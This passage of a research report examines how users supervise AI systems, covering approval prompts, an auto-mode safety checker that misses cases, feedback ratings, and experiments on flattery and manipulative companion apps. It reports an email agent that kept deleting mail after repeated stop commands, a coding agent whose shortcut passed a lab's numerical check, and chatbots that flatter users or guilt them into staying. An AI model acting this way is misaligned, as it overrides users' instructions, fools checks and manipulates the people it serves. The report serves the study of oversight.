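Users are more critical of plans than of individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of the requests. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-chat, where 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent was leaving its planning stage, although that step made up 0.1% of agent actions. The two findings may partly reflect the same behaviour, since rejecting a plan can also end the turn. A plan gives the user something readable to judge before the agent has changed anything, whereas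 a permission prompt may show only a technical command. Many rejections are probably ordinary steering, but they suggest that people are reading the plans.

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. Anthropic published this result while announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its Claude Code plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't necessarily give Claude permission to overwrite the project's history.

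Auto mode takes over a check that users perform badly, but users must still interrupt or push back when it misses something. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer reviewing one such change may do better than a tester on their fiftieth prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

### What a user needs in order to step in

The data on approvals suggest that being able to intervene is of little use to users who can't tell when they should. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh write that to intervene effectively, users need to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Users also need to see what it is doing, have real control over it, and act before the damage is done. They argue that companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause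 buttons, but neglect what users need to know and see to make good use of them.

A computational biology laboratory was testing coding agents on research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's numerical check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

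Another task involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame. The program would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, could quickly spot larger mistakes by plotting the movements of the left and right legs and seeing whether they alternated. This check works because he knows how a fly walks, but it might not reveal a shift of one frame.

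The laboratory examined the agents' work afterwards, so its experience illustrates how hard a fault can be to recognise even without time pressure. Someone monitoring a running agent has to recognise faults faster and may have a great deal to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five cooperating agents that make up Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces.

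Programmers are better placed than most people to oversee an agent, because they can test its code by running it and they get a lot of practice. Anthropic reported in a later study that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. It warned in its autonomy study that users may be slower to adopt the same style of supervision in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Interruption and pushback rates among programmers may therefore poorly predict how someone would supervise an agent that handles their taxes.

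### An agent that kept going after "stop"

Even an expert who immediately sees an agent misbehaving may be unable to stop it. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox.

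Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens older context to free up space. She said her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then began clearing the inbox without her approval.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list to keep. Over about three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and then typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it.

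The public evidence is mainly Yue's own account and screenshot. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) states that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue later asked the agent if it remembered her instruction to wait. It said that it did, and that it had disobeyed. Because her question had just reminded it of the instruction, its answer is weak evidence of what was in its context while it was deleting her mail, even though it seems to contradict her explanation.

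Yue's messages failed partly because of how OpenClaw recognised a stop command. It checked each message against a short list before the model processed it. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change, includes the old list: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Users could also type the command "/stop". The whole message had to match, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces. If Yue was using that version, "stop" alone should have halted the agent, but "STOP OPENCLAW" would have been treated as ordinary conversation.

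An ordinary message can stop an agent only if the model reads it, understands that it overrides the current task, and takes no further action. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, a message sent while the agent is working reaches the model at its next step. An action already under way can therefore continue. When software recognises a stop command, it ends the run itself, without relying on the model's judgement.

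OpenClaw soon expanded the list. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and several variants, stop words in other languages, and the exact phrase "do not do that". The code change also added "stop don't do anything". All three of Yue's commands would now work. The notes don't mention her, but the match with her wording suggests that her complaint led to the change. Yue is an alignment director at Meta, and few other users who lose their email can count on as much attention.

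OpenClaw still requires an exact match, so a message such as "stop deleting my email" would go to the model. A recognised command can fail too. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a fault that made "/stop" do nothing during a long compaction the user had started by command, because the programmers had not connected that operation to the stop system. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to shut down some of the processes it leaves running in the background, which again depends on the model following the instruction.

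## Who presses the rating buttons, and what they reward

A stop command affects one agent working for one person. A thumbs-down may help people who use the product later, though it doesn't fix the reply being rated. Companies use ratings to find faults and to decide which replies are good when they train and test new models. Finding faults this way depends on enough people pressing the buttons, and judging replies this way depends on people preferring the ones that are good for them.

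### More complaints in words than in clicks

Two teams with access to company logs have counted button presses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every reply. They took a random sample of 372 people who had made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. These people rated about 200 of their 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which is roughly one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every two people.

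Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found an even lower rate in a consumer product. The team, most of whom work at Tencent, sampled 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese chatbot and counted 65 presses of the dislike button, or 0.16%. The same sessions contained 386 messages that complained about a reply or dismissed it, about six for each press. They also contained more than 15,000 cases in which the user repeated or reworded a question, more than 230 for each press. Asking a similar question twice is only a rough sign of dissatisfaction, though the team had a language model check the matched questions.

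The dislike count comes from people who volunteered to share their logs, and volunteers may press rating buttons more than most people. The team also removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content before looking for signs of dissatisfaction, so the count may leave out some of the replies that most needed reporting.

Both teams explain the low rates similarly. Pressing a button interrupts the user and has little immediate benefit, whereas a typed complaint may produce a better answer within seconds. But it often doesn't. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of interactions ended right after the chatbot's next reply. They attribute this to poor replies, although some of these users may have left because the second answer was what they wanted.

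Written feedback is much more common than ratings. In the Google study, a language model classed about 7% of turns as negative in tone and about 1% as positive. Negative wording was more than ten times as common as ratings of either kind, and the comparison is fairly direct because it covers the same users and turns. The model's label matched human judgement for 85% of the negative messages that Nam and colleagues checked.

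Estimates of how often ordinary ChatGPT users give feedback in their messages depend heavily on which conversations one counts. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn and found praise or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of them. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much lower figure to the same project, 3.89% of 1.02 million conversations. Most WildChat conversations have only one turn, so including them lowers the rate by adding people who never wrote a second message. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because 3.89% would mean about 39,000 conversations with feedback, while the counts published in *WildFeedback* add up to about 19,000. The 12.8% figure is the better guide to how often people comment on a reply when they keep talking.

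Even that figure is probably too low. In a test on 50 conversations, GPT-4 found only 48% of the messages that human annotators judged to express dissatisfaction. About 17% of the messages it flagged were false alarms, which offset only part of the undercount.

| Signal | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Google's internal coding assistant | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
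| Dislike button | A popular Chinese chatbot | 0.16% of sessions |
| Negative wording | Google's internal coding assistant | About 7% of turns |
| Praise or dissatisfaction in the text | ChatGPT conversations with more than one turn | 12.8% of conversations |

Written feedback is often too vague to act on. *Feedback by Design* gives "wrong" and "The flow is not natural" as typical examples. When annotators labelled dissatisfaction for WildFeedback, about half of what they found was users asking for a revised answer, and just under a fifth was users pointing out a factual error. A request for a shorter poem may count as dissatisfaction, but it does not identify misbehaviour as a correction of a wrong date does.

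### What the buttons invite

The design of a rating control influences what people use it for. Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed ChatGPT's feedback controls as they stood in 2023, using a framework that asks what a design requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows:

- The controls **requested** comments in the terms AI developers use, with checkboxes based on whether a reply was helpful, honest and harmless.
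- They **demanded** that people use ChatGPT before commenting on it. A landlord who receives an abusive email written by a chatbot has no button to press.
- They **encouraged** quick, frequent ratings of single replies, mostly about how well the model performed.
- They **discouraged** groups of users from discussing a problem or submitting feedback together.
- They **refused** changes. Someone who approved of a confident answer and learned a week later that it was wrong could not withdraw the rating.
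- They **allowed** people to take their complaints elsewhere, such as to social media.

In their survey of ChatGPT users, about 76% of respondents had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to rate replies, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Kim found a similar pattern within conversations, where people who said they understood language models well pointed out errors more often. If the same holds for users in general, companies hear most from experienced and knowledgeable users, who need protection least.

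More than half of the respondents who had rated replies said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Google's developers gave ratings in only 2% of their conversations. Part of the gap must come from recruitment, since Cooper and Zafiroglu set out to find people who gave feedback. Some respondents probably also overestimated how often they pressed the buttons, which makes surveys a poor substitute for logs here.

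When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it was interested in feedback about harmful outputs, and it ran a contest with prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. Yet among survey respondents who had written comments, the most common of the listed motives was to contribute to AI development, and the least common was concern about social or ethical problems. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the feedback controls steer people towards comments on performance. Another possible explanation is that people mostly report wrong answers and technical glitches because those are the faults they see most. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who answered had used much the same controls.

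Badly designed controls are common in other products too. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined how 32 AI products and features, including ChatGPT and Gemini, collect user feedback. Common problems were hard-to-find controls, unclear wording, and little attention to what users gain from giving feedback. Someone who can't find the button, or can't tell what it is for, is unlikely to use it even when a reply is seriously wrong.

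### What a thumbs-up rewards

Even a company with plenty of ratings has to work out what they measure. Hong and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 replies that users had liked or disliked. It correctly predicted users' reactions to other replies 77% of the time, slightly better than the best of 26 general-purpose models, and was clearly better at recognising the replies that had displeased people. So the ratings do contain information about what users want.

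Accuracy is part of what users want, and it was the most common reason for success in the team's data. The most common reason for failure was that a reply was too long. Tone also affected the trained model's judgments. When the team compared replies that the model had judged differently, the more successful ones tended to open in a direct, conversational way, such as "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate", rather than with a stiffer apology that also admitted the mistake. It is reasonable to prefer short, natural replies, but a chatbot's ratings will still go up if its replies become shorter and more natural without becoming more truthful.

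Agreement can also please people, even when it harms them. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users "disempowered". They call a user disempowered if the user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what a user's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, grading each of three types from none to severe.

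| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person" | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it |
| Action distortion | The user regularly leaves significant individual decisions to it | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life |

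A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest. Severe cases were rare in the 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and the most common severe type, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of them. But moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

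To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so differences in how people rate different subjects alone don't explain it.

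They then looked at cases where the transcript suggested that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above the baseline when the user had adopted a false belief, but well below it when the user had acted, or made a value judgement, in a way that seemed untrue to their own values. Users who had done either of these often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". People seem to penalise a chatbot once they recognise that it has led them astray. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy against them hasn't recognised this, and may be grateful for the chatbot's help.

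These ratings are good evidence that a thumbs-up can accompany a harmful reply, but not that users in general prefer such replies. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the practical advice and ignored the flattery. These users also had no alternative reply to compare.

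The grades are also uncertain. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grade, but a difference of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and the comparison of ratings depends on that boundary. A case with potential for harm may also cause none. A user who asks Claude to write a difficult letter to her brother may get exactly the letter she wanted, and her thumbs-up would then be deserved.

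There is another reason to expect ratings to become less reliable as models improve. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose over the year they studied. They don't know why, but one explanation they offer is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people press thumbs-down over a broken answer and emotional or personal conversations make up a larger share of ratings.

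Whether users' preferences affect the next model depends on how the company trains it. Many developers train a preference model to score replies by how much people are expected to like them, then use those scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random, so the preference model did not strongly favour such replies but did little to filter them out.

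### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably helped make a chatbot worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had around 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

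Late in training, a model writes practice replies, and the company's software scores them with several "reward signals". These may cover whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) had criticised this explanation as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one published on 2 May. It described the use of ratings as one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had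 been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released it.

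The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had also rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up. If users rate flattering replies more highly, a model trained on those ratings will become more flattering and then do well in a test that uses them. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged the replies by a different standard.

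After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

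Public complaints seem to have contributed to the rollback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained that the model was obsequious before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's first account thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this". But neither account states that complaints caused the rollback or how much they mattered compared with the company's own monitoring.

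If users did catch the fault, one likely reason the A/B test had not is that averages hide minority reactions. If most people mildly enjoy being flattered and a few find it alarming, the average rating can still go up. A public post lets those few be heard and lets other people check whether their own ChatGPT is doing the same thing. Cooper and Zafiroglu observed that the official controls discourage that kind of discussion. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. They might not have noticed if ChatGPT had become slightly more flattering each month for a year.

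OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to expert testers, and might let some users opt in to trying new versions early. It also said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Both accounts date from the week of the rollback, so they are evidence only of what OpenAI intended to do.

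The two accounts show that ratings have a mixed record. As noted earlier, OpenAI had made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts by using replies that users flagged as untrue. Users could check those replies and disliked being misled, whereas many of the people affected by sycophancy liked the replies they got.

### How many reports a company needs

Low rating rates matter less for some faults than for others. The table applies the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, to a fault that one affected person in a thousand reports (*p* = 0.001), a rate invented for illustration. The rates measured at Google and Tencent can't replace it because they cover all replies, and people presumably press thumbs-down more often after a bad one.

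| People who meet the fault | Chance of at least one report | Expected number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 1,000 |

This calculation is too optimistic, because *p* varies from fault to fault. It implies that the company behind a popular chatbot, which can easily show the same fault to 10,000 people, should hear about nearly every common problem. But suppose that half of all faults annoy people, who report them at a rate of two in a thousand, and the other half please people, who never report them. The average rate is still one in a thousand. When 1,000 people meet an annoying fault, the chance of a report is 86%, but the chance for a pleasing fault is zero however many people meet it. Across both kinds, the chance is 43%, compared with the 63% that the average rate suggests.

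Faults that people like also attract praise, which the formula doesn't include. Suppose 10,000 people receive a flattering reply, and ten press thumbs-down while 50 press thumbs-up. Under the formula, the ten reports mean the company has detected the fault. But 83% of the ratings are positive, so the company may decide to train the model to give more replies like it. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, on a much larger scale.

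A report can also go unnoticed among all the others. Suppose a company receives 100,000 thumbs-down a day. Even if the product doesn't change, chance will typically move that total up or down by about 300 (the square root of 100,000). To stand out clearly, a new fault might have to add three times as much, or roughly 950 thumbs-down in a day. If one in a thousand people who encounter the fault reports it, about 950,000 people would have to encounter it first.

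The company can do much better by sorting the ratings by topic. If replies about medicine doses normally receive 100 thumbs-down a day, for example, 30 extra would stand out just as clearly when the company looks only at those replies. It would take about 30,000 affected people to produce those 30 extra ratings. One clear written report of a dangerous dose could be enough, if someone reads it and understands why the dose is dangerous.

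## Experiments and surveys on noticing faults and leaving

In an experiment, researchers can choose the chatbot's fault in advance, assign people to it at random and ask them about it. When they study chat logs or ratings, they have to judge afterwards whether a reply was bad and guess whether the user noticed. Recent experiments have tested flattery, false answers, pressure to keep talking and misunderstood questions. People tended to object to faults that looked rude or strange, but often accepted ones that sounded kind or sensible.

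### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often chatbots side with people who ask for advice. The 11 models they tested, all available in 2025, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

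Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or opposed them. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got disagreeing ones.

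| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Flattery also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of the flattered participants did so, compared with 75% of those the chatbot had disagreed with.

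The flattered participants also rated the chatbot's replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live chats, they rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They described it as objective about as often as other participants described the disagreeing version that way.

Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations drew a higher share of thumbs-up, but that finding covers only Claude users who chose to rate. In these experiments, participants were randomly assigned to receive flattery or not.

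However, the experiments did not compare flattery with good advice. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the disagreeing version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint. Some participants may well have been in the right about their own conflict, and for them the disagreeing version was the one that misbehaved. People may also prefer a flattering chatbot to a scolding one without preferring it to a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

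Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but there was no sign that the reply swayed them less.

### A chatbot with a record of being wrong

Bad advice should be easier to catch on questions with a definite answer than flattery is in a quarrel between friends, which may have no clear right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much people still relied on it.

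People learned to distrust an unreliable chatbot only if they found out the right answers. When Jones and colleagues revealed the answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable chatbot and 48% for the unreliable one, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive.

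Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning, rather than starting out wary and slowly coming to trust it. They stopped only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was most closely associated with success among the persuasive strategies that Jones and colleagues identified in the conversations.

The questions were hard to check. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. The instructions for the first experiment also forbade looking anything up. Someone who knows the subject or opens a source should do better. But outside an experiment, people may never learn whether a chatbot's answer was right, unless they can test it the way programmers test code.

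Professional knowledge may only partly help users reject a chatbot's wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. Even in clear-cut cases, the ASHAs followed 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers, compared with 84.7% of its correct ones.

People who notice a fault do not always act on it. In the pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), an experiment on computer security advice, some participants followed a chatbot's inaccurate advice even though they distrusted it. The pilot was too small to show how common this is.

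### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A companion app can also misbehave as the user tries to leave. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their makers benefit when people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined three collections of chatbot conversations and found some form of goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

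The researchers then held 200 conversations with each of six companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, hooks or pressure, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies.

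The 37.4% figure depends on a broad definition of manipulation. About a third of the replies counted as manipulative suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which some people would call friendly.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

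| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
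| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The hook in the last row kept them longest, about six times as long as the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages. It looks so large partly because most people who got the neutral farewell left without writing again.

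People who got the hook seem to have stayed out of curiosity. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hook rated their curiosity 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who got a neutral farewell. Both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally. The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

With the other replies, by contrast, anger helped to explain why people wrote more messages, though not why they stayed longer. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" after the chatbot "grabbed" them. The evidence about anger is weaker because participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, so some of the anger may have come from what the chatbot said later.

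De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75.4% of these, the participant said again that they were leaving. 42.8% were polite about it, and only 14.8% reacted negatively. One answered the chatbot's pleas with "You have been more than enough". A company that measured only minutes and messages would not be able to distinguish these people from satisfied customers.

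The hook also put people off the least. Those who read it rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to do both. A company that tracked only complaints and departures might therefore remove the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one.

The participants had only just met the chatbot, and the researchers were paying them and had told them to say goodbye. They may have been in no hurry to leave, and even the hook kept them for less than two minutes on average. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

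One participant complained without being asked, posting a screenshot of the goodbye on Reddit, where the discussion drew 25 comments. Several people called the chatbot's behaviour "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive". De Freitas and colleagues ran the experiment on people's intentions to leave or warn others partly because of this reaction.

### Mistakes that look stupid

Strange mistakes can also drive people away, even when they are no worse than ordinary ones. In the study registration *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, Raux (2024) predicted that people would be less willing to use a chatbot after seeing it misunderstand a question in a way no reasonable person would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) report the results in *Human Learning about AI*.

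The chatbot was Dewey, which answers questions on a parenting website by choosing from a set of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. For example, one parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install a car seat would be just as useless as a recommendation for baby food, but it would be a much more understandable mistake.

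Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations between Dewey and other users. The first three contained useful answers and the last two contained failures. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either understandable failures or odd ones, which other parents had rated as equally unhelpful.

| | Understandable failures | Odd failures |
|---|---|---|
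| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell after both kinds of failure, but the drop was 75% larger after the odd ones. Later use differed in the same direction, though that comparison includes only about 15 people in one group and six in the other.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge a chatbot as they would judge a person. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem incompetent at everything, but Dewey answered most questions well. They found the same habit in an experiment with school mathematics problems. People lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, although how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

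For oversight, this means whether users leave is a poor guide to how dangerous a fault is. A parent who gets baby food advice knows at once to ignore it. A wrong medicine dose in an otherwise sensible answer could do far more harm but reduce users' trust in the chatbot less.

The experiment cannot show how many people leave after an error, because everyone saw two failures. Participants were also watching other people's conversations and deciding whether to try the chatbot, rather than whether to abandon one they already relied on. The only evidence on people who have switched comes from surveys. BetaNews' *Half of consumers experience AI bias* describes a survey of more than 6,300 people by the testing company Applause, in which 27% said they had replaced one chatbot with another because of its performance. The sample included software developers and professional testers, who probably notice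 more faults than most people and may find switching easier.

### What users say about themselves

Surveys can reach people who left no trace in a chat log, but the results depend on who is surveyed. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half never use chatbots. A problem that affects a third of users therefore affects about a sixth of adults. According to Search Engine Journal, 45% of non-users in the survey gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them. Non-users would include people who gave up on chatbots after getting bad answers, as well as people who never tried one. A survey of current users would miss both.

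Many current users keep using chatbots despite having concerns about them. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain. Among active users, 83.9% had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them at least weekly. Although 89.5% of users felt responsible for checking replies, 35.5% said they rarely or never checked replies that sounded confident. F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits from public worry about technology. Respondents may also have exaggerated how often they check, since most considered it their responsibility.

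Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they had talked to AI instead of people for serious conversations. These teenagers could have received harmful replies, but the figure doesn't show how many did.

Swearing is one of the few reactions measured by both surveys and message counts. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most people surveyed by the software company Tidio said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once. In November 2026, another company, Searchable, published an analysis of messages that US users had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the previous year. It found that a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot (Cawley, 2026, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*).

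The two results need not conflict, because Tidio asked whether people had ever sworn at a chatbot, while Searchable counted one year of messages on particular products. Shao and colleagues classed 0.9% of Claude conversations as rude, a much lower figure that is also compatible with Searchable's. If each conversation had a 0.9% chance of being rude, someone who held 45 conversations would have about a one in three chance of being rude at least once.

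Searchable's analysis found that 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood a request, according to a Taiwanese news article by 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*. Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. Insulting users got their problem solved 24% of the time, compared with 35% for other users. People are more likely to swear when a problem is already hard to solve, so this difference doesn't prove that insults make chatbots less helpful.

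People's stated intentions can differ widely from what they do next. In the Dewey experiment, only 6.5% of those who chose the chatbot link after seeing understandable failures asked it anything within three weeks, compared with 2.3% of those who chose it after seeing odd failures. Dreyfuss and Raux identified users by internet address, so they may have missed people who switched to another connection, but the gap between choosing the link and using the chatbot is still large. Participants who told Cheng and colleagues that they would return to a flattering chatbot, or told De Freitas and colleagues that they would leave a pleading one, may have predicted their own behaviour no better.

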